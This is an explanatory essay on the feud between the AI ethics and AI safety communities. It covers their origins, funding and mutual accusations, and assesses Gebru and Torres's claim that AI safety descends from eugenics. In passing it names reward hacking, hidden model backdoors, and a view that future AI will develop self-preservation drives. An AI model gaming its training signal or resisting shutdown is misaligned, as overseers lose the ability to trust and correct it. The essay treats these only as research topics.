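# What AI ethics and AI safety advocates have said about each other's origins and motives

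## Who are the two camps, and what does each say about the other?

Two communities of researchers and campaigners warn the public about artificial intelligence. AI ethics deals with discrimination, surveillance, labour exploitation and concentrated power in AI systems. AI safety deals with keeping advanced AI under human control and preventing catastrophe, including human extinction. Both want companies and governments to take more care, but many of their members are suspicious of each other. Each side makes claims about the other's origins, funding, motives and blind spots.

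### The people and the institutions

AI ethics took shape as a research field in the late 2010s. Its two main conferences, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), both began in 2018. That year, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, which measured how the accuracy of commercial gender-classification software varied with the skin type and sex of the person photographed. Gebru later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute and became one of AI safety's best-known critics. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the field to critical theory (roughly, the study of how power works through institutions and ideas), science and technology studies, and applied ethics. Someone with that training who sees a lending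 model turn women down will ask whose interests the model serves and who is accountable for it before asking how to retune it.

AI safety is the older concern. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, has argued since around 2000 that a machine more intelligent than people could kill everyone. Early homes for the idea included the institute he co-founded, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. Roytburg and Miller credit a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, with turning the philosophers' fears into an engineering agenda. It set out five research problems, among them "reward hacking", where a system scores well on its training signal without doing what its designers intended. Amodei now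 runs the AI company Anthropic. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) point out in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* that safety still has no peer-reviewed conference entirely its own. Researchers often publish in preprints and blog posts.

AI safety drew people, arguments and money from several overlapping movements. The rationalist community grew up around Yudkowsky's writing and the website LessWrong, which he started in 2009. Its members try to reason better, often using probability theory, and they began worrying about AI early. Effective altruism (EA), named in 2011, uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. Many effective altruists give to global health or animal welfare. Others believe in longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

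Longtermism leads easily to concern about AI. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna mainly finance, told a Harvard audience in 2022 that it meant an event that could "destroy the entire future". If people who might live thousands of years from now count as much as people alive today, even a small cut in that risk can outweigh a great deal of good done in the present. The worry is usually about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical or prospective system able to do most of the intellectual work that people do. Definitions differ, and some are far more demanding. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) used the term for systems better at scientific and technical research than the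 best human scientists.

People can belong to the safety camp without any of this. Many work on reward hacking with no view about the far future, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list the idea that all safety researchers are committed longtermists among the oversimplified stories in circulation. The meanings of the labels also vary. According to ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia*, a press guide to the factions, "AI safety" used to mean practical matters such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing. Many writers use "AI alignment" for research on making powerful systems do what people want, and the two descriptions that follow use "alignment" for the safety camp.

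### Two descriptions from 2022

In November 2022, Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, was on leave at OpenAI and five months into working on AI safety. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, a talk to the university's effective altruism club, he said that AI ethics and AI alignment sound like synonyms to an outsider, but he had learned that they are "two communities that despise each other". He compared them to the People's Front of Judea and the Judean People's Front, the rival splinter groups in the Monty Python film.

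Aaronson warned that he would "oversimplify radically", then explained what each camp feared. Ethics people worry that current systems are racist, because a model trained on racist text will produce more of it, and that greedy companies will misuse the technology to get even richer. Alignment people worry that AI will become superintelligent and destroy the world. In their stock example, a factory owner tells such a system to make as many paperclips as possible, and it converts the solar system into paperclips. He could see why each group thought the other was missing the point. He thought politics made things worse, since ethics people were "almost all on the political left" and alignment people were often centrists or libertarians. He wanted a single field for the whole range of worries.

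Three months earlier, the journalist Kelsey Piper had described much the same divide in a Vox article, *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers* (Piper, 2022). She wrote that ethics teams focus on data privacy and on bias, such as a system that gives a woman a lower credit limit than a man with identical qualifications. Alignment teams, in her account, fear that oversight and training methods will stop working as systems grow more powerful, until people have handed the future to machines whose goals they do not understand. In a passage that the Genetic Literacy Project (2022) republished, she called them two camps that "sometimes stridently dislike each other". She wrote that ethics people see alignment researchers as ignoring real present problems and obsessing over future ones that may never arrive. Piper also noted that by 2022 the two sides were often working on similar problems,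 a point that people tend to leave out when they retell the dispute.

Aaronson and Piper were both closer to the safety camp. Aaronson was on OpenAI's staff and speaking to effective altruists, and Piper wrote for Future Perfect, a Vox section about finding the best ways to do good, which is close to effective altruism's own aim. Their descriptions of AI ethics leave out much of the field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh reviewed 1,775 papers from FAccT and AIES and found, besides bias, work on people who have no recourse against automated decisions, algorithmic management in the workplace, data collection without consent, environmental costs and the abuse of crowdworkers. Many of the 1,780 safety papers they reviewed cover problems less exotic than the paperclip scenario, such as adversarial attacks, hidden backdoors in models, and failures on data unlike the training data. The mathematician Olle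 Häggström (2024) still found more truth in Aaronson's Monty Python line than he would have liked, though he called it "overly pointed".

The dislike reached a much larger audience in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a safety organisation, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed. *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) reports "deeply-felt criticism" of the letter from people who worked on AI policy, and describes an emerging conflict of identities. Roytburg and Miller treat the letter as common ground, citing broad support for it across both communities. Both accounts can be partly right, because a call for restraint could attract signatures from either side while its talk of future dangers infuriated some people already campaigning for restraint.

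### Four kinds of claim

The claims people in each camp make about the other concern its origins, money, motives or judgement. These four kinds of claim need to be separated because they require different evidence and people move from one to another within a paragraph.

On the ethics side, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that the movements around AI safety, which they group under the acronym TESCREAL, descend from eugenics. The safety side has a weaker counterpart to this argument, that AI ethics grew out of left-wing politics. Aaronson's remark about the political left is a mild form of it, though he offered it to explain the bad feeling between the camps and did not conclude whether ethics scholars were right.

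The accusations about money come mostly from ethics scholars, who say that tech billionaires fund AI safety. Grant records and company accounts can settle much of this argument. Aaronson began his lecture by admitting that he had meant to enter these thoughts in an essay contest run by the FTX Future Fund, the charity of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, whose fortune had just vanished in a financial scandal. But AI companies fund ethics work too, and Piper wrote that more major AI labs had ethics teams than alignment teams.

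Motives are the hardest to establish because they are private. Some ethics scholars say that warnings of extinction are marketing for the companies that issue them. The ITPro Today guide reports a similar suspicion about the pause letter, that Elon Musk, who was reportedly about to launch his own lab, backed the pause to gain time to catch up. Critics of AI ethics, some of them from the safety side, say its real aim is politics or "content policing", meaning control over what chatbots may say. Some observers suspect every side, as in *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023).

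Finally, each camp questions the other's judgement, saying it has its priorities or its facts wrong. Ethics advocates make the argument Piper reported, that money, talent and attention go to unlikely disasters while people whom AI systems already harm wait for justice. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* adds that public debate muddles speculative dangers with present ones. Safety advocates reply that ethics scholars overlook scale, since no present harm compares with the death of everyone. Some call them "AI capability deniers", a label Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite as a caricature. Roytburg and Miller also describe a more practical objection, that demands for "justice" or "inclusivity" give an engineer nothing definite to build.

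"Distraction" can fall into two of these categories. Some people mean that talk of extinction draws attention away from discrimination, which is a claim about effects that one could in principle measure by following budgets and headlines. A person can believe this without also accusing particular people of planning it in bad faith.

### How far the camps overlap

The labels "the safety view" and "the ethics view" would be fairly accurate if the two communities were isolated from each other. The evidence on whether they are is mixed, and some of it is weaker than it first looks.

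Roytburg and Miller collected 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and mapped who had written with whom. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one camp, yet 51% of authors with two or more papers had published work that touched both fields. These figures are hard to reconcile, because Roytburg and Miller define an in-group tie as safety with safety or ethics with ethics, and about half of the regular authors belong to neither pure group. The 83.1% therefore depends heavily on how one counts the mixed authors' ties. The test for mixed work is also loose, because they sorted papers by keywords and one stray term from the other field is enough.

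Their comparisons with chance are more informative. Within five steps of co-authorship, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs can reach each other, against 21.5% when the labels are shuffled at random, which is a moderate gap. They also stress that the best-connected 1% of authors carry 58.0% of the shortest paths between the camps, but the figure is 52.9% even with shuffled labels, because a few busy people hold most co-authorship networks together.

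Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model score nearly all of their 3,555 AI ethics and safety papers for engagement with the other field and for integration of the two, and checked 272 of the scores by hand. They found disengagement in 95.4% of cases. They classed only 32 papers, 26 of them from ethics, as "radical confrontation", meaning that they reject the other field's framing outright. This looks more like indifference than hostility, although disengagement is a broad category that includes, for example, a paper on unfair loan decisions that had no reason to mention extinction. Their sample also leaves out social media and forums such as LessWrong, so the count of 32 is a poor measure of how often people in the two camps attack each other.

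Some people belong to both camps. Atoosa Kasirzadeh has published work on injustice in the proceedings of an ethics conference and has also argued that today's algorithmic bias and a future loss of control belong on one continuum. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI now works to bring the two fields together. The two camps also share substantial topics, including how to explain a model's decisions, whether benchmarks measure what they are supposed to, and whose values a system should follow.

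Experts' opinions about AI don't divide into ethics and safety camps either. Field surveyed 111 people with machine-learning experience and found two clusters of belief. People in the first see future AI as a controllable tool. They think it will have no goals of its own, people can always switch it off, and talk of catastrophe is overstated. People in the second see it as an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives to preserve itself. These clusters don't correspond to ethics and safety. Field asked nothing about discrimination or labour, and people in the "tool" cluster tended to want AGI sooner, which is not a typical position among ethics scholars. One respondent did sound like an ethics scholar, writing that the pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways".

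About 77% of respondents to Field's survey agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least about a fifth agreed with both. Field also found that people who knew less of the safety literature worried less, and suggested that unfamiliarity explains some of the scepticism. This suggestion, from the safety side, politely questions the sceptics' judgement, and the support for it is thin. The correlation between knowing one core safety concept and rejecting the "overstated" statement was only 0.23, and people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it. Only about one in ten of those Field emailed replied, and the ten or so safety researchers who did came mostly from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey.

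## What is the charge that AI safety descends from eugenics?

The harshest account of AI safety's origins appears in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, which Gebru and Torres published in the online journal First Monday in April 2024. The paper is mainly about why companies are racing to build AGI. Gebru and Torres argue that seven overlapping ideologies motivate much of the race, and that these ideologies grew out of twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They include safety advocates because, in their view, people who fear AGI and people who long for it share a picture of what it could do. "AI safety descends from eugenics" is shorthand that leaves out most of this argument.

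### Torres's break with longtermism

Torres spent about a decade in the movement they now attack, and in 2017 they published a book defending the general idea of longtermism. They turned against it in July 2021 with *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*, an essay in Current Affairs. The essay begins with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major funder of work on existential risk, who had told CNBC that climate change would not be an existential risk without a "runaway scenario". Torres called the remark perplexing, though it makes sense on the usual definition of existential risk, since most climate disasters would kill many people without wiping out the species. Torres objected to ranking disasters this way at all, arguing that it trivialises the Second World War and the Holocaust and gives people an excuse to play down comparable atrocities in future. Later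 that year, in *Against longtermism*, an essay for Aeon, Torres called longtermism quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world.

Torres has since explained the change of mind in a public conversation with Gebru, Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*. After Torres started reading scholars who were not white men, the techno-utopian vision began to seem impoverished. Torres also studied population ethics, which asks how much the number of people who will exist matters, and found the arguments for longtermism weaker than they had hoped. They had also read the history of utopian movements that became violent. Many of those movements had combined a vision of a perfect future with broadly utilitarian reasoning. Torres saw the same combination in longtermism, where the promise of paradise for trillions of people makes it hard to rule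 out any means as too terrible.

Eugenics became Torres's main theme in 2023, after they found an old message in which Bostrom claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people. Bostrom had sent it to the Extropian mailing list, a forum for transhumanists in the 1990s. He apologised for using a racial slur but, according to Torres, did not withdraw the claim. In Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*, Torres predicted that if powerful people in rich countries carried out the longtermist programme, societies would become more uniform and less free, global inequality would widen, and white supremacy would become more entrenched. Torres thinks the old eugenicists wanted roughly the same outcome.

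Gebru had disliked effective altruism since someone described it to her more than ten years earlier. Using data to give money away efficiently struck her as too abstract and too removed from the people around her. She could ignore it then, but she told Torres that this changed when its believers stopped being a fringe and began to fund and run the companies that dominate her field. She proposed a joint paper on eugenic thinking in the AGI movement. She had expected to find only undertones of eugenics, and was surprised to find what she considers a direct link.

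### Two waves of eugenics

Francis Galton, the Victorian scientist who founded eugenics, argued in 1869 that people inherit their abilities and that well-chosen marriages over several generations could produce a highly gifted race. He coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. Positive eugenics meant encouraging people with supposedly good traits to have more children, while negative eugenics meant stopping the supposedly unfit from having any. California sterilised people by force from 1909 to 1979, and Nazi Germany used its programme as a template. Gebru and Torres call these efforts to control who reproduces first-wave eugenics. According to Jaiswal's (2025) summary of their paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they date its decline to the 1970s.

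Second-wave eugenics, in their usage, has the same goal of better human beings but a different method. First-wave eugenicists had to change a whole population's breeding over many generations. Genetic engineering, which arrived in the 1970s, raised the prospect of improving people within a single generation, and by the 1980s enthusiasts were also talking about nanotechnology. Torres traces the second wave to these developments, while Jaiswal says it emerged in the 1990s. The newer programme is usually called "liberal eugenics" because individuals would choose their own enhancements without orders from the state. Torres doubts that it would stay liberal in practice, and Gebru and Torres find it hard to believe second-wave writers who say they have left the old prejudices behind.

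The biologist Julian Huxley connects the two waves. He popularised the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay, in which he wrote that the human species could "transcend itself" by taking control of heredity, and he was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Torres argues that Huxley and other eugenicists of his time extended the older project by reasoning that if breeding or technology could produce the best possible humans, there was no reason to stop at humans. Gebru and Torres hold that the rest of the bundle grew out of transhumanism and so descends from first-wave eugenics. Much of this genealogy therefore depends on how much later transhumanists took from Huxley and a few of his contemporaries.

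### The seven ideologies

Torres (2023), in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, explained the letters one at a time. Transhumanists want to use technology to make people smarter, healthier and longer-lived, until they become "posthuman". Extropianism, the first organised transhumanist movement, was libertarian. It formed around the Extropy Institute from 1988 and looked forward to limitless growth in intelligence and order. Singularitarians expect a Singularity, when self-improving AI outruns human understanding, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil has predicted it for 2045. Modern cosmism, which the AI researcher Ben Goertzel set out in a 2010 manifesto, is the hope that posthumans and uploaded minds will spread through space and re-engineer the universe. Torres treats the last three as variations on transhumanism.

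The remaining letters stand for movements that look less exotic, and Torres describes their history as a series of steps. According to Torres, rationalism arose because building a utopia will take many clever people doing clever things, and effective altruism applied much the same tools to morality. Longtermists start from the effective altruists' wish to help as many people as possible and extend it to everyone who could ever exist in the universe. Bostrom estimated that the accessible universe could hold 10⁵⁸ digital people living in computer simulations. Torres compares that number with the 1.3 billion people who live in multidimensional poverty today. If the aim is to help as many people as possible, the digital people take priority.

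The expected value is enormous even with far more cautious inputs. If there is a 1% chance that the future could contain 10⁵² digital lives, that is 10⁵⁰ lives in expectation. Cutting the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰, is then worth 10³⁰ lives. In the passage that Torres quotes, Bostrom gives the result as a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰, which seems to understate it by a factor of ten billion. Either number makes almost any good that a person could do in the present look negligible, which is Torres's complaint.

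Gebru and Torres found it unmanageable to explain which movements each person in their paper belonged to, so Torres proposed a single word, "TESCREAL", with "TESCREAList" for a believer. Bostrom alone needed a long explanation. In Torres's account, he was a transhumanist and an Extropian, expected a singularity, was close to Goertzel, the rationalists and the effective altruists, and helped to found longtermism. His institute at Oxford also shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism for years.

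Torres has not always used "TESCREAList" in the same way. Early in the 2023 essay, they defined it as someone who endorses most or all of the bundle. Later in the essay, they proposed applying it to anyone "linked to more than one" of the ideologies, and gave Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, among the examples. The looser definition is very easy to meet because longtermism came out of effective altruism, so nearly every longtermist is linked to two of the seven, even one with no interest in cryonics or colonising space. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan raises a broader doubt about whether the label explains anything.

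### What is supposed to hold the bundle together

Gebru and Torres give four reasons for treating the seven ideologies as one: common roots and overlapping communities, belief in both utopia and apocalypse, discriminatory attitudes, and influence through wealthy backers. The overlap between communities is the easiest to accept, since the same people appear on the same mailing lists, boards and conference programmes.

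Gebru and Torres argue that the bundle resembles a religion because its adherents believe in utopia and apocalypse. Kurzweil has written that people will "transcend our frail bodies". The philosopher David Pearce, who founded the World Transhumanist Association with Bostrom in 1998, hoped for the complete abolition of suffering. Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that doom is the default outcome if people build a superintelligent system without aligning it to human values, but he still thought people should build an aligned one. Gebru and Torres also find precedents for the utopian side in first-wave eugenics, such as Galton's novel about an ideal society in which people had to pass mental tests before they could have children.

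Gebru and Torres's evidence for discriminatory attitudes begins with the Extropian mailing list. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a digest of their paper, describes 1996 messages in which leading members ranked races by intelligence. Other members worried that the press might brand them neo-eugenicists or neo-Nazis. Gebru and Torres, who regard *The Bell Curve* co-author Charles Murray as a scientific racist, also point out that prominent figures in the bundle have cited him approvingly. They trace the bundle's interest in IQ to the first-wave eugenicists, who used intelligence tests to sort the "fit" from the "feeble-minded".

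Two of Gebru and Torres's examples are stronger evidence because they go beyond private messages. One is a list of existential risks that Bostrom published in 2002, which included "dysgenic pressures" as well as nuclear war and a takeover by superintelligent machines. He suggested that an advanced civilisation might depend on having enough intellectually talented people, and that less talented people seemed in some places to be having more children. He hedged the claim, but it is a worry about who reproduces, which is closer to the first wave of eugenics than to the second. Because it appears in a founding text of existential-risk research, it is some of the best evidence Gebru and Torres have that the old concern continued after the methods changed.

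The other example is PELTIV, short for "potential expected long-term instrumental value", a score that the Centre for Effective Altruism tested for ranking people. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, reported that people lost points for an IQ below 120. People who worked on global poverty or climate change also scored low, and those who worked on AI scored highest. A trial by a movement's central organisation is better evidence about the movement than an old email, although testing a score is not the same as adopting it.

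Gebru and Torres go further than this evidence supports. In their abstract, which Gebru's institute DAIR quotes on its website, they write that racism, xenophobia, classism, ableism and sexism "remain widespread within the movement to build AGI". Torres described their first Truthdig article on the subject as cataloguing some of the more egregious instances. Such a catalogue shows that some influential people hold these attitudes, but not how common the attitudes are. Gebru and Torres also attribute the attitudes to the movement's eugenic roots. That claim needs separate evidence, because a preoccupation with IQ in a community of programmers and mathematicians could have other sources.

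Finally, Gebru and Torres cite donations and investments to argue that the ideologies shaped the AI industry because believers had the money to act on them. According to Globaia, the billionaire investor Peter Thiel gave more than $1.6 million to Yudkowsky's institute. He also backed the AI company DeepMind early on, as did Musk and Tallinn, and Bankman-Fried's businesses put $500 million into Anthropic.

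### From ancestry to conduct

Gebru traces her "direct link" through Goertzel. He and Cassio Pennachin edited the first book on artificial general intelligence, published in 2007, which gave the field its name. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, had suggested the term. Goertzel wanted what he called "transhuman AGI", and Gebru concluded from his writings that he wanted to build it to create posthumans. If she is right, the wish for beings superior to humans was part of the AGI project from the start.

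Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument. An engineer who builds a bridge or a translation program knows what it is for and can work out which tests it should pass. AGI, they argue, has no such specification. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, while Goertzel and Pennachin described a program with "its own thoughts, worries, feelings". Gebru and Torres call such systems "unscoped" and argue that nobody can design adequate tests for a system that is supposed to do anything under any circumstances, so nobody can show that it is safe.

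Their example is Galactica, a language model that Meta advertised as able to summarise academic papers and solve maths problems. Users soon got authoritative-sounding nonsense out of it on subjects from crushed glass to antisemitism, and Meta took down the public demo after three days. Gebru and Torres argue that developers can't make a general-purpose system safe by testing one use at a time, because the list of uses never ends, and that a developer who promises a system that can do everything has chosen to make testing impossible.

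Gebru and Torres also describe harms to people outside the AI companies. Kenyan workers earned as little as $1.32 an hour labelling descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI's filters, and some said the work had left them mentally scarred. Larger models use more energy and need datasets too big for anyone to check. LAION-5B, a set of about five billion images that developers used to train image generators, went offline in December 2023 after researchers found child sexual abuse material in it. Claiming that a model is general can also hurt competitors. A technology chief at Lesan AI, a start-up that translates Ethiopian languages, said investors had walked away because they believed OpenAI and Meta had made the company obsolete. Gebru and Torres cite evidence that the large models do poorly in those languages.

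None of these complaints depends on a link to eugenics. Without one, a system with no defined purpose would be just as hard to test, and the Kenyan workers' pay would be just as low. Gebru and Torres use eugenics to explain why people keep pursuing a goal that looks so ill-defined to an engineer, and why the harm falls mostly on marginalised groups. Someone could reject the link and still accept the paper's closing recommendation that companies build tools with defined jobs.

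The last step in the argument concerns accountability, and it is where AI safety matters most. Gebru and Torres argue that when companies describe their products as thinking or nearly conscious, people blame the machine for its mistakes and forget who built it. Gebru told Time that the image of a sentient machine with no humans involved is "part of a concerted effort to hide what's going on". She and Torres think talk of existential risk has a similar effect, because it lets companies racing to build AGI call themselves AI safety organisations and present themselves as guardians of humanity's future while they release unsafe products and gather power. In their view, this talk attracts money to the race, then draws scrutiny away from its present harms.

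### Two sides of the same coin

Gebru and Torres say that the AGI utopia and the AGI apocalypse are "two sides of the same coin". Gebru argued in the Truthdig conversation that the same small group keeps repeating a cycle. In her account, Musk, Thiel and others funded DeepMind to build a beneficial AGI. When Google bought DeepMind, they panicked, and Musk and others founded OpenAI to save humanity from the wrong AGI. Some of OpenAI's staff then left to found Anthropic because they thought OpenAI was not careful enough. In 2023 Musk signed the Future of Life Institute's pause letter and then started xAI. Gebru said he announced xAI the next day, but Globaia's chronology dates its founding to three months after he signed.

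According to Torres, "doomers" such as Yudkowsky and "accelerationists" such as the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen disagree mainly about how likely AGI is to kill everyone. Both expect that if AGI goes well, people will live far longer, become far more intelligent and spread through space. Torres also wrote that longtermists founded the field of AI safety because a safe AGI would make those future lives more likely.

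People with the same hopes can want opposite things now, which is a difficulty for Gebru and Torres's argument. Yudkowsky wants governments to stop anyone from building AGI soon, by bombing data centres if necessary, while Andreessen thinks building it is a moral obligation. To show that fear of AGI helps drive the race to build it, Gebru and Torres have to show that people who fear it helped to run that race. Their best evidence is how the companies were founded. Tallinn invested in DeepMind and co-founded two organisations devoted to existential risk, and DeepMind's founders approached Thiel for money after the 2010 Singularity Summit. The argument is harder to apply to campaigners who have never worked for an AI company or invested in one.

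Other safety advocates arrived without any connection to the bundle. Gebru said that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning who now warn about extinction, did not originally belong to it. She suggested that Hinton had come closer through his former student Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Bengio through a conversation with Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. Bengio's change of mind is one reason she calls the movement a secular religion. But an argument may also change a scientist's mind, and Gebru did not say how she would tell this from a conversion.

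### The limits they set themselves

Gebru and Torres write that the ideologies drive the AGI race "even though not everyone associated with the goal of building ..." to them, and they accept that many researchers do not know how close their work is to the bundle. Torres also wrote that not every TESCREAList holds the most radical views, though the most influential figures often do. In the same essay, Torres granted that "of course" the profit motive drives Microsoft and Google, and called the bundle a "no less integral" part of the explanation. They have not tried to measure how much each contributes to the race, which would probably be very hard to do.

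Gebru and Torres do not object to AI in general or to caring about the future. They want researchers to work on tasks narrow enough to have safety protocols. In the Truthdig conversation, Torres described themself as a passionate advocate of long-term thinking who worries about climate change and nuclear waste for the sake of future generations. Both reject the idea of a duty to fill the universe with as many people as possible. Gebru added that many peoples outside Europe have long traditions of thinking about their descendants and never needed longtermism to do so.

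Since the 2024 paper, Torres has restated the thesis in *TESCREAL*, a reference entry for Oxford University Press. They date the movement to the early 1990s and give it another root besides eugenics, nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism. They recommend the framework for studying the causes of the AGI race, while other critics study its consequences for workers, artists and the environment. In this new version, the movement's logic is that humanity must build AGI as quickly as possible, provided that its builders can control it. This describes the founders of OpenAI better than Yudkowsky, who has spent years asking them to stop.

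## Does the history bear the eugenics charge out?

The lineage that Gebru and Torres draw requires that Julian Huxley brought eugenics into transhumanism, that the Extropians of the late 1980s got their transhumanism from him, and that the founders of AI safety got theirs from the Extropians. Huxley's eugenics and the Extropians' influence on Yudkowsky and Bostrom are beyond dispute, but the evidence linking Huxley to the Extropians is much weaker. Even if all three links held, they would apply only to a few founders, and many people who now work on AI safety came to it from elsewhere.

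### Huxley the eugenicist and Huxley the transhumanist

Huxley belonged to the British Eugenics Society for decades. According to the historian of ideas Dunér (2025), in *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism*, he was a fellow from 1925, a council member from 1931 and vice-president from 1937 to 1944. He chose the word "transhumanism" in February 1951, when he sketched what he called a new religion for the future, and became the society's president two years after he published the essay that made the word known.

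Readers who come to Huxley's *Transhumanism* (1957, reprinted in Ethics in Progress in 2015) from Gebru and Torres may be surprised that it doesn't mention eugenics, genes or heredity. People often attribute to the essay a plan to take control of heredity that comes from his other writing. Huxley defines transhumanism in the essay as "man remaining man, but transcending himself". He compares humanity to someone who has become "managing director" of evolution without asking for the job and can't refuse it, and he says it should start by finding out what people are capable of. His suggestions mostly concern education and surroundings. He argues that schools should bring out children's talents, calls ugly towns immoral, and says people could learn mystical ecstasy much as they learn tennis.

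Huxley wanted "quality of people, not mere quantity", and therefore a policy to hold back population growth. He had been a vice-president of the Eugenics Society, so "quality" probably had a eugenic meaning, though he doesn't say whose children he has in mind.

Elsewhere he argued explicitly for eugenics, and Dunér shows that he did so into the late 1960s. He proposed "pre-adoption", in which a woman would conceive by artificial insemination from a selected donor. Dunér reads his transhumanism as a plan to improve the species biologically as well as socially, perhaps until it became a new species. Other scholars see mainly a programme of social and cultural change, and the essay on its own supports that reading. Dunér has the better case because she follows the idea through decades of his work. She also says that his later eugenics was not based on race and did not necessarily involve coercion.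 In 1926 he had already dismissed talk of "eugenic policemen" as a travesty.

The link between transhumanism and eugenics is documented. Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism", was a committed eugenicist and probably saw the two as parts of one project.

### How much reached the Extropians

Max More, who co-founded the journal Extropy in 1988, set out modern transhumanism in a 1990 essay. He has said that Huxley's use of the word was discovered "years after the term was independently coined" by the new movement. Natasha Vita-More, another pioneer, calls the supposed connection a misconception. The historian Elise Bohan also rejects it, although Dunér notes that Bohan relied on More and Vita-More for that conclusion.

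Dunér found that in a 1991 glossary in Extropy, More wrongly credited Huxley with coining "transhuman" and himself with coining "transhumanism", which was Huxley's word. So More knew of Huxley about a year after his founding essay. When he printed another list in 1993, he left out Huxley's name and defined a "transhuman" as someone on the way to becoming "biologically, neurologically, and genetically posthuman". Dunér does not accuse him of dishonesty and allows that he may have invented transhumanism independently. She thinks he may have dropped Huxley because his name next to the word "genetically" would have suggested an uncomfortable link to eugenics, or he may not have known that Huxley had discussed enhancement in such concrete terms.

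By then the word had been circulating among futurists for more than twenty years. D. S. Halacy borrowed Huxley's concept for a 1965 book on cyborgs, and the psychologist Abraham Maslow told a colleague in 1967 that he had found Huxley's "trans-humanistic" useful. Robert Ettinger, who promoted cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), wrote about "transhumanity" in 1972 and later could not remember where he had picked up the word. The futurist FM-2030 thought he had come up with "transhuman" while teaching, but Dunér found Halacy and Maslow on FM-2030's reading lists. One of the books More recommended in 1990 mentions "Sir Julian Huxley's 'trans-humans'". These ties between readers and books are looser than ties between teachers and students or within one organisation.

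The new transhumanists adopted some of Huxley's ideas along with the word. Like him, they thought that humans were an unfinished species, that evolution was speeding up, and that people should take charge of it. Ettinger, who helped to start the movement, compared himself with the eugenicists, complaining that they had expected change to take generations when genetic engineering could improve people who were already alive. This is almost exactly the distinction Gebru and Torres draw between first-wave and second-wave eugenics.

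The Extropians did not adopt Huxley's politics. In the 1930s he wanted a scientific elite to plan society, whereas they rejected planning from the first issue of their magazine and favoured a free market. More lectured on how humankind could transform itself without "the oppression of central control". The historian Alison Bashford thinks the place of the individual is the only real difference between Huxley's project and theirs. It's a large difference, since California's forced sterilisations depended on state power.

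Dunér says it would be wrong to equate transhumanism with early twentieth-century eugenics, and she doubts that history would have gone differently if Huxley had never coined the word "transhumanism". She is also skeptical of the ancestors transhumanists choose for themselves. Ettinger began his story with Gilgamesh, and More proposed a calendar that starts in 1620 with Francis Bacon's *Novum Organum*. Dunér argues that Enlightenment thinkers could not have seen humans as an unfinished species, because that idea depended on Darwin's work.

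The link from Huxley to the Extropians is therefore partial. The same reasoning would also tie medical genetics to eugenics. The historian Diane Paul has shown that most pioneers of human genetics were active eugenicists, and Nathaniel Comfort finds a "eugenic impulse" in medical research that aims to relieve suffering as well as to perfect people. By that standard, a clinic that tests for inherited disease has a more direct link to eugenics than Max More does.

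### From the Extropians to Yudkowsky and Bostrom

The link between transhumanism and AI safety is also documented, and records are plentiful from the 1990s on because much of the history took place on mailing lists. Yudkowsky joined the Extropian list as a teenager. In 2000 he and two backers founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Bostrom wrote to the same list, and his World Transhumanist Association was founded in 1998. Dunér places both men's institutes among organisations close to transhumanist ideas.

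The fear of AI is harder to trace to the Extropians, who prized what More called "dynamic optimism". Yudkowsky started his institute to bring about superhuman AI as soon as possible, but over the next few years he concluded that it would kill everyone unless somebody first worked out how to give it the right goals. His branch of AI safety began as a disagreement within transhumanism. He kept the movement's hopes for the future, as Gebru and Torres say, but he broke with most of it over whether to rush to build superhuman AI.

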